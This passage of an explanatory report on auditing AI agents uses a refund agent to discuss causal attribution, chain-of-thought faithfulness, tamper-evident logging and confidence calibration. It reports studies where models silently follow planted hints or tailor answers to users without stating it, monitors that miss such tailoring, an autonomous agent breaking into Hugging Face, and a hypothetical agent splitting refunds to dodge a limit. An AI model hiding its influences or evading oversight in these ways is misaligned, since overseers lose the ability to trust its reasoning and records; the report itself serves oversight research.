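| Current policy in place of last year's | 80% |
| Loyalty sentence removed | 85% |
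| Both changes | 10% |

The policy and the sentence were each enough to produce a refund without the other. Changing only one therefore makes little difference, and leave-one-out wrongly suggests that neither was to blame. Hu and colleagues propose a measure of causal contribution that has the same weakness and would give the contractor's stale index a score of only 0.15. The sample is also small. With 20 reruns per row, the difference between 95% and 80% is the difference between 19 refunds and 16, which could easily be chance.

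Shah divides credit among combined causes using the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages what each cause adds over every order in which the causes could be added. The old policy raises the refund rate by 75 percentage points when the loyalty sentence is absent (from 10% to 85%) and by 15 when it is present (from 80% to 95%), an average of 45. The sentence adds 70 points without the old policy and 10 with it, an average of 40. The two averages add up to the whole 85-point gap.

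Testing two suspected causes takes four combinations, but testing ten would take 1,024, so Shah's software tests only a sample. Shah applies the method to an agent's steps rather than its inputs, and checked it on a simulated three-step run that failed only if two particular steps both went wrong. The method gave those two steps scores of 0.44 and 0.45 and the third a score of about zero. The scores totalled 0.909, against a true value of 0.91. This is good evidence that the arithmetic works, but Shah's demonstrations used imitation tools, and rerunning the whole refund with the real payment service would pay the customer again.

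After a document is deleted, the model can also draw on its training to give the same answer. If last year's policy was on the shop's public website, the model may have learned it, and removing the retrieved copy would change little. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* adapts leave-one-out to distinguish the influence of retrieved passages from that of training. It ignores negative scores, converts the rest into shares, and credits a passage if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. But because the shares add up to one, at least one of them is always that large, so the rule credits some passage whenever any removal lowers the output's probability, however slightly. For the shop, replacing the old policy with the current one is a better test than deleting it, because it shows what would happen after the repair.

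If the decision step had ten pieces of input and each needed 20 reruns, testing one refund would take 200 extra model calls. At 1,000 refunds an hour, the shop would test only disputed decisions. It can test them later if it has kept the full text of the inputs, not just digests, and the supplier still offers the same version of the model.

### Cheaper estimates

Several methods try to predict the effect of removing part of the input without testing every removal. ContextCite (2024) runs the model with different combinations of passages missing and fits a simple statistical model to the results. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) avoids a separate run for each removal by learning to predict the effect from attention weights, which govern how much a model draws on each earlier word. *The Why Behind the Action* (2026) first tracks how the likelihood of an action changes over the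 agent's history to find the important component, then tests individual sentences inside it.

Liaw and colleagues prove that, for an error of about ε, their method needs on the order of √log(1/ε)/ε model calls, however long the input is, and that no method of the same general kind can do substantially better. The guarantee assumes stability, meaning that the effects of combinations of words die away quickly enough. They tested the method on a model with about one billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. The method also needs access to the model's internal calculations. Because it estimates leave-one-out scores, even a perfect estimate would miss the two causes in the refund example.

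*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such methods work on agents. The researchers took recorded runs, many from simulated customer service, and wrote 1,396 questions about them, such as which policy governed a cancellation or where a reservation number came from. Each question has one correct source step, which an AI model proposed and people checked. The main test used 1,041 questions about runs by GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model whose internals aren't public, so the researchers ran the transcripts through small open models instead.

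Their own method shows a small model the real action and an alternative, for example cancelling and not cancelling. It then calculates how sensitive the choice is to each word of the history, and gives more weight to words related to the question.

| Method | Model runs per question | Correct source ranked first | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | About 41 | 32–45% | 9.6–12.9 |
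| ContextCite | 64 | 37–42% | 9.9–16.0 |
| Liu and colleagues, one small model | 2 forward, 1 backward | 38–57% | 2.1–2.8 |
| Liu and colleagues, three small models | 6 forward, 3 backward, plus another model if they disagree | 64.5% | 7.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 reading the transcript | 1 | 60.4% | 14.1 |

(The ranges cover three small models. A forward run processes the text once, and a backward run calculates the sensitivities.)

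Even the best system picked the wrong source more than a third of the time. The larger problem is that an answer counts as correct if it matches the labelled visible basis for an action, which Liu and colleagues say doesn't establish causes inside the model that acted. In a separate test on runs by open models, some outside models were better at finding the labelled sources than the model that had taken the action, which would be odd if the labels captured what had influenced that model. The 64.5% therefore mostly measures how well software finds the grounds for an action in a transcript. Finding them would save an auditor time, but the engineer still wouldn't know whether GPT-4.1 would have acted differently without them.

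### Tracing the model's computation

Researchers can also look inside a model if they have its files, which anyone can download for *open-weight* models. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined a DeepSeek model that had judged whether pieces of code contained security flaws. They trained simple classifiers on its activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, to detect whether its reasoning had identified a flaw. The classifiers did well, but so did others that read only the text. A good score therefore didn't show that the model had used the information.

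They then flattened the pattern in the activations that corresponded to "identified a flaw" during a fresh run to test whether the verdict would change. It changed in 15 of 59 cases, compared with between 5 and 11 when they flattened random patterns. This is some evidence that the pattern helped cause the verdict, though the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.051). Each case took one run with this pattern flattened, five with random patterns flattened and two unaltered runs.

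In another experiment, an appeal to authority in the prompt changed models' answers. Li and colleagues tried seven methods to find a compact mechanism behind the change, but none succeeded. They note that the cause could be spread across the network, or that their methods could have missed a compact one.

The shop couldn't use this approach on a hosted model, because the supplier doesn't release the activations. Even with access to them, the engineer would get a test for one concept, built from many examples, but the question is whether one policy file caused the decision in one run.

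### The model's written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Storing it requires no extra model calls, and it often reads like an answer to the engineer's question. In run 7F31, the stated reason was that no rule excluded signed deliveries. In the scheme of Wang and colleagues, this is a declared link, the weakest kind. Asking another AI to check the reasoning doesn't establish what caused the decision. According to *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), the second AI can assess whether the text plausibly supports the answer, but it has no access to the computation.

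To test whether a model's written reasoning includes what caused its answer, researchers ask it a multiple-choice question, then ask again with a hint such as "a Stanford professor indicates the answer is A". If the model switches to A, the hint probably caused the change, so they check whether the reasoning mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39% of the time.

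*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) extended the test to 12 open-weight models, with 498 questions, six kinds of hint and 41,832 runs. The share of hint-driven answers that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Acknowledgement was lowest, at 35.5%, when the hint was a statement that the model had already given a certain answer. Three ways of classifying the same answers produced results almost 13 percentage points apart, so these rates depend partly on the method used.

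In a companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched for words related to the hint in 10,506 cases where a model had followed it to a wrong answer. In 55.4% of cases, the words appeared in the reasoning but not in the answer shown to the user, and in 11.8% they appeared in neither. None of the 819 visible answers from OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B contained any of these words. Words such as "source" and "pattern" can appear for other reasons, so the reasoning may have acknowledged fewer hints than these figures suggest. Still, a shop that stored only the reply to the customer would lose most of what the model wrote about its influences.

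It isn't always possible to keep a model's full reasoning, because most suppliers of the newest closed models return only a summary of it. These models still follow planted hints. According to Li and colleagues, a summary may leave out uncertainty and reversals, and may make the reasoning look more coherent than it was.

The refund agent also gets most of its data from tools, while the early hint tests put the hint in the user's message. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies...*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two routes in 15 open-weight models, including large recent ones such as DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6. They asked the models for views on contested matters, such as a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, and included evidence of the user's leanings. The evidence was either a plain summary or raw material such as emails, and the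 same text appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's reply.

They counted how often an answer that matched the user's leanings came with reasoning that stated a decision to tailor it. In every model, this was rarer when the evidence of those leanings came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and it was also rarer when the evidence was raw material. The difference between message and tool ranged from 8 percentage points in GLM 5.2 to 77 in OLMo 3.1-32B. But answers followed the evidence at broadly similar rates from either source, between 43% and 58% of the time across the four conditions. If half of all answers follow the evidence and the reasoning states the decision to tailor in a fifth of those, 40% of all answers are tailored with no record of the decision.

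Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap between the two routes by at most 7 points. Gema and colleagues studied opinions rather than refunds, and a model would more naturally mention a policy than a wish to please. But the refund agent receives the policy, the order and the courier's reply through tools, and influence that came through tools was more likely to go unmentioned.

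### Using incomplete reasoning to detect misconduct

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that these experiments count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, since any short text must leave out much of what a model computes. When models could write more, they mentioned hints far more often, up to 90% of the time in some settings.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, argues that a model uses its chain of thought as a scratchpad. The model can absorb a simple hint without writing anything, but has to work through a complicated plan in writing. In *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite “Unfaithfulness”* (2025), METR gave three models mathematics problems they couldn't solve, along with clues to the answers. Some clues stated the answer, while others required the model to do a calculation or solve a puzzle. In 21,272 runs where the model needed written reasoning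 to use the clue, METR found only three in which it plausibly neither showed its working nor mentioned the clue.

Another model, OpenAI's o3, also read the reasoning without seeing the clue. It detected 99.3% of the runs that had used a clue and correctly identified 96.2% of those that hadn't. It caught about 99% even for the simplest clues, where the reasoning often didn't mention the clue. When a model reaches the right answer without doing the mathematics, the gap in its reasoning is easy to see.

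METR used an unusual prompt to make the models rely on the clues, and the models are now old, but its distinction is still useful for the shop. Weighing a policy against a courier's reply is easy, so the model could do it without writing down what decided the outcome. Splitting one large refund into several below the €100 limit would take planning, which would be more likely to appear in the reasoning. False alarms would still be a burden. If 10 of the 1,000 runs in an hour involved misconduct, a detector with METR's accuracy would catch nearly all of them and also flag about 38 innocent ones.

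More recent results suggest that detection will often be harder than this. When Gema and colleagues asked two AI monitors to spot answers tailored to the user, the monitors did worse in the conditions where models more often hid the tailoring. Access to the reasoning detectably helped the stronger monitor, GPT-5.6-Luna, only when the evidence had come through the user's message. In Li and colleagues' study of security flaws, a panel of three OpenAI models received the code, the model's reasoning and answer, and the correct answer. Across three models' work, the panel marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect.

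Li and colleagues propose that anyone relying on written reasoning should label each link in it as supported, unsupported or assumed. The stated reason in the refund record links the payment to the missing signature rule, and that link is "assumed" until the engineer reruns the decision with the current policy.

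## Can an outsider trust the record?

The engineer can assume that the record of run 7F31 is accurate, because the shop's own software wrote it and the engineer works there. A customer suing the shop can't assume this, because the shop has held the record all along and has a reason to alter it in its own favor.

Someone at the shop could *edit* an event, so that the courier's reply no longer mentions a signature. They could *delete* the event that retrieved the old policy, or *reorder* events so that a clerk's approval comes before the payment. They could also *fork* the record, giving the customer one version and the regulator another. Some events may never have reached the record, because of a crash, a missing wrapper or a deliberate omission. Cryptography deals well with changes to a record, but much less well with events that were never recorded.

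### Chaining the events

The usual protection is a *hash chain*, in which each event contains a digest of the event before it. Here is the refund trace as a chain, with invented digests cut to four characters:

| Event | Content | Digest of the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read order 88310, €48 | none |
| 2 | Retrieved policy passage e5d2 | 3b7a |
| 3 | Courier: delivered, signature on file | c914 |
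| 4 | Decided to refund in full | 58f0 |
| 5 | Paid €48 | a2d6 |

Suppose someone changes event 3 to "no signature". Anyone checking the chain recalculates the digest of event 3 and gets, say, 71bb, but event 4 still contains the old digest, 58f0. To hide the change, the forger has to put 71bb into event 4, which alters the digest of event 4, so event 5 has to be changed too. Deleting event 3, or swapping it with event 2, breaks the chain in the same way.

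However, the chain doesn't protect its last event, which in a refund is the payment. A forger could change the payment in event 5 to €18 and the chain would still verify, because no later event holds the digest of event 5. A forger could also delete event 5, and the links between the other four events would stay intact. The shop could run one chain through all its refunds. At 5,000 events an hour, another event would then usually follow the payment within a second and hold its digest.

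That still doesn't stop a forger who controls the whole log. In *Halo-record*, a news report on an open-source logging tool of that name, Zorz (2026) points out that an operator can delete a bad day's records, recalculate every later digest and leave a consistent file. Computers calculate digests in microseconds, so the shop could reseal a day of refunds in seconds. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, adds a sequence number to each event to expose gaps, but a privileged user can renumber the events too.

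### Trees and published digests

The shop can get around this by giving a digest to a witness it doesn't control, since a witness run by the shop would prove nothing to a customer. According to Zorz, the witness needs to record only the number of events in the log and the latest digest at regular intervals. If the shop later changes or removes anything logged before one of these entries, its log will no longer match what the witness recorded.

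The customer would need the later part of the log, though, including other people's refunds, to check a single event against the latest digest of a chain. A *Merkle tree* avoids this. The software calculates a digest for each event, joins the digests in pairs, calculates a digest for each pair, and repeats until one digest, the root, is left. The number of places in a tree like this must be a power of two, so the software adds three extra copies of event 5 to the refund trace's five events to fill eight places.

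To prove that event 3 belongs to the tree, the shop gives the customer event 3 and three digests: one for event 4, one for the pair of events 1 and 2, and one for the half of the tree that contains event 5. The customer combines them in order and compares the result with the published root. For a tree of 1,000 events, the proof needs only ten digests, and the customer learns nothing about the other refunds. If the customer and the regulator receive different versions, at most one version will match the root.

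### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, a study from September, measured what each protection adds. They built five versions of a recorder, each adding one layer to the version before:

1. A plain text log.
2. Structured fields for the proposed action, policy checks, approval, execution, effects, sources, code versions and delegation.
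3. A hash chain.
4. A Merkle tree for each batch of 100 events, with each batch's root linked to the root before it.
5. Publication of each linked root on a public blockchain.

They then tampered with a synthetic log of 10,000 events at ten positions, including the last two. The detection rates appear here with the cost of recording each event:

| Version | Edits | Deletions | Reordering | Forks | Median time | 99th percentile | Bytes |
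|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20.3 µs | 0.03 ms | 272 |
| Structured fields | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 6.0 µs | 0.01 ms | 476 |
| Hash chain | 90% | 90% | 100% | 0% | 48.2 µs | 0.08 ms | 477 |
| Merkle trees | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 48.8 µs | 4.1 ms | 512 |
| Published roots | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.6 µs | 30.0 ms | 512 |

The hash chain missed changes at one position in ten, the last event, for the reason the refund trace illustrates. The Merkle tree caught that change because the recorder had already sealed the batch. This works only if the forger can't replace the sealed digests too. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that detecting a deleted ending after a break-in requires a copy held elsewhere. Only publication exposed forks, because each branch of a fork is internally consistent. There were no false alarms.

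Bindschaedler and colleagues write that the full system adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, but their results show that these totals include the 20 microseconds and 272 bytes used by plain logging. The protections and structured fields together added about 27 microseconds and 240 bytes. Every hundredth event also seals a batch, which takes about 4 milliseconds, and preparing the blockchain transaction raises this to about 30. Still, recording a ten-second refund with five events would typically take about a quarter of a millisecond, and nobody would notice an occasional pause of 30 milliseconds. On 38 events from real coding agents, the pattern was similar and the median times were shorter. *AuditWeave* (2026), a separate logging library, recorded about 44,600 chained events a second on one processor core.

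From measurements on a test network, Bindschaedler and colleagues projected that publishing 100,000 events would cost $2.30 on a cheap secondary blockchain and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. The shop produces that many events in 20 hours and a batch of 100 in 72 seconds. Until the shop publishes a batch, a forger can rewrite it without contradicting any public record. A blockchain makes sense mainly when the two sides of a dispute never agreed on a witness. Otherwise a timestamping service is simpler, and storage that nobody can overwrite is enough for internal audits.

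The researchers also tested how easily an investigator could find events in each log. They planted failures in synthetic logs, such as a malicious instruction in a retrieved document, and wrote queries about them. A text search of the plain log for policy checks returned 79 events, only one of them correct (a precision of 0.013). A search for a delegated action returned 13, again with one correct (0.077). Queries on the structured fields returned only correct events. The version with structured fields but no hash chain did equally well, so the result supports using good fields but didn't test tamper evidence. The same people wrote the failures and the queries, so an investigator facing a real incident would probably do worse.

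Most of the workloads were synthetic, and the baseline was a plain log rather than a mature audit system. The study didn't test lighter-weight alternatives such as signed digests. The recorder protects the events it receives but doesn't guarantee that it receives all of them, and the study states that completeness is not a goal.

### Proof of what ran

A tamper-evident log can contain a reply that the model never gave. If the shop falsely writes "the model chose refund" to the chain, the chain preserves the false entry. To rule that out, a regulator needs evidence from someone other than the shop.

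One source of evidence is a notarised web session, which doesn't require the model supplier to change anything. *VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to agents that use hosted models. The shop's program and a separate server, the notary, jointly set up the encrypted connection to the supplier, and neither can complete it alone. Only the shop's program can read the messages. When the session ends, the notary signs a digest-like commitment to the transcript. The shop can show the regulator the relevant parts of the transcript without revealing its passwords, and the regulator can check them against the signed commitment.

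On the first message, notarised calls typically took 15–80% longer than direct ones. A call to GPT-4o, for example, went from 2.2 seconds to 3.3. The delay grows because each request resends the whole conversation, and by the 32nd message notarised calls took roughly two to seven times as long as direct ones. A refund needs only a few model calls, so the early figures are more relevant to it.

Even if a session is genuine, though, it may not be the only one. The shop could ask for the decision 20 times and keep the proof of the reply it preferred. It could also present an old proof again, since the scheme doesn't protect against replays. Grigor and colleagues assume that the supplier is honest, too. The regulator learns that the reply came from the supplier's server, but must still trust the supplier's claim that the model behind it was "supplier-large-0820".

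*Attested hardware* can provide evidence about the program itself. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026), a paper on services that pass requests to models, describes how. The processor runs the program in an isolated region that even the machine's operating system can't read or alter. The platform calculates a digest of the program and signs it with a key that traces back to the hardware's maker. An outsider compares this digest with the one expected for the published program. A match shows which code ran, but that code could still be faulty or written to deceive, so somebody has to inspect the source code and confirm that it produces the same digest.

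The checks can be slow. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) measured attestation times of 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Repeating all of them for each refund would lengthen a ten-second run to about 35 seconds. The shop could reuse most of the results between runs, and attesting the input and output adds only about 0.2 seconds. Running the software inside protected hardware adds less overhead. Haddadi (2026), in *AgenTEE*, reports less than 5.15% for agents on Arm processors.

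Grigor and colleagues also tried relaying web sessions through attested hardware instead of a notary, which added only about 1–20% overhead. But the relay handles the messages unencrypted, so they recommend it for public data such as market prices. Mathematical proofs of the computation would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are far too slow for current models. In Grigor and colleagues' comparison, a proof took about 15 seconds for a network with only 61,000 parameters.

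### Events that nobody recorded

The problem of missing events remains unsolved. In July 2026 an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and took about 17,600 actions over five days. Brian Kuan, who wrote halo-record, told Zorz in an interview that only some of the agent's logs could be retrieved.

Losses from crashes are the easiest to prevent. Shaw (2026), in *No Decision Without a Record*, tested a service that approves or refuses an agent's tool calls and records each answer in a hash chain. In one setup, the database confirmed each entry before writing it to disk. Crashing the database then lost seven decisions that the agent's software had already received, at least one in each of five runs, yet every chain still passed verification. When the service saved each entry to disk before answering, none of the decisions it returned were missing in 70 runs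 with 13 kinds of fault.

The shop could adopt this rule, since one customer's chain on Shaw's laptop could handle a median of 58.5 decisions a second. It would have to decide whether to refuse refunds when the log is unavailable or pay them and mark the gap. The log would also show which refunds were approved, rather than which were paid. In Shaw's tests, 4,548 decisions reached the agent's software too late to be used.

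Deliberate omissions, and omissions built into the software, are harder to detect. The program that runs an agent, often called its harness, normally also writes the agent's record. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none whose records an outsider can check without trusting the framework. *From Agent Traces to Trust* likewise found little reporting of tamper-evident or attested traces in the work it surveyed. Dai and colleagues then modified one harness so that it left out or invented a model's message in 28 runs, and the harness's own hash chain passed verification every time.

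They also found a harness that omitted events without any interference. SWE-agent, a widely used coding agent, accepts one tool call at a time. When the model sent several at once, SWE-agent rejected the reply and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. Faults of this kind affected 19 of 28 runs in one set, but their records looked complete.

Comparing a record with a second one exposes alterations far better than reading it carefully. When Dai and colleagues altered 115 records in one place each, panels of three people noticed 37% of the changes, and the AI reader with the fewest false alarms noticed 49%. For the comparison, their software logged the traffic between the harness and the model, along with the processes and file changes on the machine, in a place the harness couldn't reach. Using rules fixed in advance, the comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false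 alarms on 84 unaltered records. The operator could rewrite the second record too, so they also retrieved the model supplier's copies of all 708 calls, which matched exactly. The tasks were short coding jobs, and a different agent might act in ways that these two logging points don't cover.

Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, makes this a general requirement. A company that says it logs every action needs an independent record that no action can bypass, and an auditor has to check each record against the other. For the shop's payments, the independent record could be the payment service's statement. If a payment on the statement has no matching event in the log, the log is incomplete. If an event has no matching payment, the payment failed or someone invented the event. The events also need enough detail to compare. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that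 records a call to a database but omits the query and the result, so nobody can reconstruct the action.

The statement wouldn't show the outdated policy, because the search in step 2 happens inside the shop. But the agent then sends the policy text to the model supplier in its prompt. If the supplier keeps a copy of that call, an outsider could find the old policy there even if the shop had deleted the event.

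Sometimes no outside record covers everything. For such cases, Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, adapts a method that estimates the size of hidden populations from the overlap between incomplete lists. Suppose the refund agent also updates customer accounts, and 900 updates appear in both its log and the accounts' final state, 90 only in the log, and 50 only in the accounts. If the two sources miss updates independently, the estimated number missing from both is 90 × 50 ÷ 900, or 5.

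Theodoro tested this method on a system whose logging components he shut down and restarted during each run. The 95% interval contained the true count in 269 of 277 runs. Another 23 runs had technical problems, and if these count as failures the rate falls to 89.7%, too low to show that the method met its 90% target. A greater weakness is that the method assumes independence. In a simulation where the logs lost 20% more of the actions that also left no mark in the final state, the interval contained the true count only 19% of the time, with no warning in the output. People hiding actions would probably choose ones that leave no other mark, so the method suits accidental losses better than concealment.

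Numbering every action at a gateway is simpler and often more accurate, but it fails if actions can bypass the gateway. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway on attested hardware, so an outsider can confirm that an unmodified recorder was in place. They haven't built this, and it would still work only if the agent had no other route to the payment service.

### Where the trail leaves the company's code

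An accurate record can also lead to something an outsider can't inspect. Bekavac and Mayer (2026) studied this in the recommender of the social network X, which has published about 615,000 lines of its code. They began with the timeline users see and traced each component back to what supplies it. They graded components by what the release contains: the logic and its settings, the logic alone, only a call to an outside service, or only a name.

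The code that builds X's timeline has 13 places where an outsider can't trace decisions any further. For instance, a model called Navi predicts 15 ways a user might react to a post, and the weighted sum of the predictions sets the post's rank. The release includes neither the model nor the weights that X uses, since all 30 weights in the code are set to zero by default. Grok, X's language model, labels posts as spam or low quality. The code contains the filters that can remove posts with certain labels, but not the labels' definitions or the prompts that produce them.

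Bekavac and Mayer also found 36 references to missing settings in old code that the current timeline doesn't use. An auditor who didn't check whether the code could still run would have reported these as gaps too. Bekavac and Mayer examined the September 2025 version and didn't analyse the rewritten one that X published in January 2026. X released code but no logs of individual decisions, so it may also hold internal records that fill the gaps.

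Publishing more code would only partly help an outsider check Grok's labels. X stores each label when Grok produces it and uses that same label whenever it ranks the post later. Even an auditor who had the prompt and the model's files might get a different label by running Grok again on the same post, so they would also need the stored one.

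## Where does a confidence score come from, and what does it mean?

The confidence score of 0.95 in the record of run 7F31 means that 19 of 20 parallel answers chose "refund". It estimates how often the model would give the same answer again, but the shop wants to know how often refunds like this one are right. Other methods would have given the same decision a different score.

### How software produces a score

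A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and then picking one. If the agent's answer is the single token "refund" and the model gave it a probability of 0.97, the software can use 0.97 as the score. For a longer answer, it multiplies the probabilities of all the tokens, or averages their logarithms so that long answers don't automatically score lower. It can also calculate the *entropy*, which measures how widely the model spread its probability over the possible tokens.

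Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* that these scores can make a model seem unsure of a fact when it is only unsure of the wording. "Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" mean the same thing, but the model divides its probability between them. One way around this is to show the model its own answer and use the probability it gives to the word "True". All these methods need token probabilities, which most commercial services don't release, according to Matsnev (2026) in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*.

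The agent can also state its confidence as a number. This works with any model and adds only a line or so of output, but the numbers tend to be too high. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave 100 difficult programming tasks to three leading models of the time, then asked a second copy of each model to review the finished code and estimate the chance that it worked. GPT-5.2-Codex estimated 73% on average, against a true success rate of 35%. Gemini 3 Pro estimated 77% against 22%, and Claude Opus 4.5 estimated 61% against 27%. Asking the reviewer to look for bugs before estimating lowered the estimates by up to 15 percentage points, but they were still too high.

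A single stated number can also combine different kinds of doubt. The refund agent might be unsure because the evidence conflicts, or because the customer didn't say which parcel was missing, and only the second problem calls for asking the customer. Matsnev asked agents for two numbers, one for confidence in the next action and one for how incomplete the request was. The agents became better at recognising requests with missing details, but their average success rate fell from 27.8% to 27.0%. Matsnev attributes the drop to the longer prompt, though a difference that small could be chance.

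The shop's own method is to ask the same question repeatedly and measure agreement. It needs only the model's text, but every extra answer is another model call. When the answers are free text, the software first has to decide which ones mean the same. *Semantic entropy* does this with a second model that puts two answers in one group if each implies the other, and then calculates the entropy of the groups. For groups of 19 and 1, this is

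−(0.95 × ln 0.95 + 0.05 × ln 0.05) ≈ 0.20,

where 0 would mean complete agreement. If the 20 answers all had different wording and the software treated each as a separate answer, the result would be ln 20, or about 3.0.

The grouping is harder with agents. As Lin and colleagues explain, two different database queries may return the same result, and two identical calls may have different effects if something changed in between. The score also depends on the settings. At a temperature of zero, nearly all 20 answers would usually agree, even on a doubtful claim. Twenty answers is also a small sample. A model that chose "refund" 85% of the time would choose it in at least 19 of the 20 answers in about 18% of such tests.

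Researchers with access to a model's activations can use them to train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to predict whether a run will succeed. Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed from the Start*, did this for three small open-weight models in a crafting game and a simulated online shop. After the agent's first action, the probes predicted failure at least as well as a classifier that saw only the agent's behaviour did at its best, two or three rounds later.

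Other results for probes are less encouraging, because a probe may detect that a task is hard, and hard tasks fail more often. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* covers probes in mathematical and similar reasoning.

That paper (2026) does report, though, that the length of the reasoning, the form of the answer and the difficulty of the problem all predict whether an answer is right, so a probe can do well without detecting anything else. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) trained probes on runs with normal tools. When tested on runs under attack, the probes didn't consistently beat entropy, token probability or agreement between samples.

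Finally, a company can train an estimator on past runs with known outcomes to predict a run's outcome from features such as its token probabilities or length.

| Score | Computed from | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability or entropy | The model's probabilities for each token | Token probabilities |
| Stated confidence | A number the model writes | Text only |
| Agreement or semantic entropy | Repeated answers to the same input | Text only, but many calls |
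| Probe | Activations | The model's internals and labelled runs |
| Learned estimator | Features of the run | Labelled runs, and often token probabilities |

### Calibration and ranking

Confidence scores are calibrated if, at every value, the score equals the share of decisions given that score that turn out to be right. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) measures how far a set of scores falls short of this. The calculation sorts decisions into bins by score, finds the gap between the average score and the share of right decisions in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighted by bin size. The best possible ECE is zero, but the result depends partly on the number of bins and where they begin and end.

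*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right decision scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, where a right decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0. Lower is better, and poor calibration and poor ranking both raise it.

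Suppose an accountant checks ten refund decisions. Five had a score of 0.9, and four of those were right. The other five had a score of 0.6, and two of those were right.

- **ECE:** the gaps are 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1 and 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. Each bin holds half the decisions, so the ECE is 0.15.
- **AUROC:** six right and four wrong decisions make 24 pairs. The right decision has the higher score in 12 pairs, the two tie in 10, and the wrong one is higher in 2. That gives (12 + 5) ÷ 24, or 0.71.
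- **Brier score:** the squared differences are 0.01 for each of four decisions, 0.81 for one, 0.16 for two and 0.36 for three. They add up to 2.25, so the average is 0.225.

Now suppose the software gives all ten decisions a score of 0.6. Six of the ten were right, so the ECE falls to zero. But every pair is now a tie, so the AUROC drops to 0.5, and the Brier score rises slightly, to 0.24. Anyone comparing the two methods by ECE alone would choose this one, even though its scores can't help the shop decide which refunds to check.

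Kaddour and colleagues rescaled GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates by fitting a curve from the stated numbers to the actual outcomes, and the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01. This kind of rescaling doesn't change the order of the scores, so the AUROC stayed at 0.58, not much better than guessing.

A high AUROC can mislead too. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one task nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every attempt its task's failure rate, without looking at the attempt, has an AUROC of 0.90 across all 20 runs. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.5 because all ten have the same score.

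The effect was just as strong in large collections of runs. In 80,036 recorded runs by three Llama models, the failure rate for each combination of task and model predicted outcomes with an AUROC of 0.945. Predictors that read the run itself did much worse at comparing attempts by the same model at the same task, with AUROCs of 0.52 after two turns, 0.54 after five and 0.65 after twenty. For a stronger coding model, they were still at chance after twenty turns. Probes were also weak early in a run. Ruan and colleagues compared runs of different tasks, so their results may partly reflect task difficulty.

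A score that measures only difficulty could still be useful to the shop, because the shop handles each claim once and a clerk's time is best spent on the hard ones. But the claim in run 7F31 wasn't hard. The signature ruled out a refund under the current policy, so a score based on the type of claim would probably not have been low.

### From steps to runs

The shop might score each of the agent's five steps and try to combine the scores. Suppose every step has a score of 0.95 and all the scores are perfectly calibrated, so in an hour of 1,000 runs, each step goes wrong in 50. Suppose also that a run succeeds only if every step is correct. The share of successful runs then depends on how the errors overlap:

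- If no run contains more than one error, 5 × 50 = 250 runs fail. The success rate is 0.75, the lowest possible.
- If all the errors fall in the same 50 runs, only those 50 fail. The success rate is 0.95, the highest possible.
- If errors are independent, the success rate is 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77, and about 226 runs fail.

The step scores are identical in each case, so no formula that uses only those scores can give the right answer in all of them. Lin and colleagues prove this with two steps that depend on one coin toss. Each step succeeds half the time, but they succeed together either half the time or never, depending on whether they need the same side of the coin or opposite sides.

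Multiplication does work if each probability is conditional on the earlier steps having gone right:

P(all five right) = P(step 1 right) × P(step 2 right, given step 1 right) × … × P(step 5 right, given steps 1–4 right)

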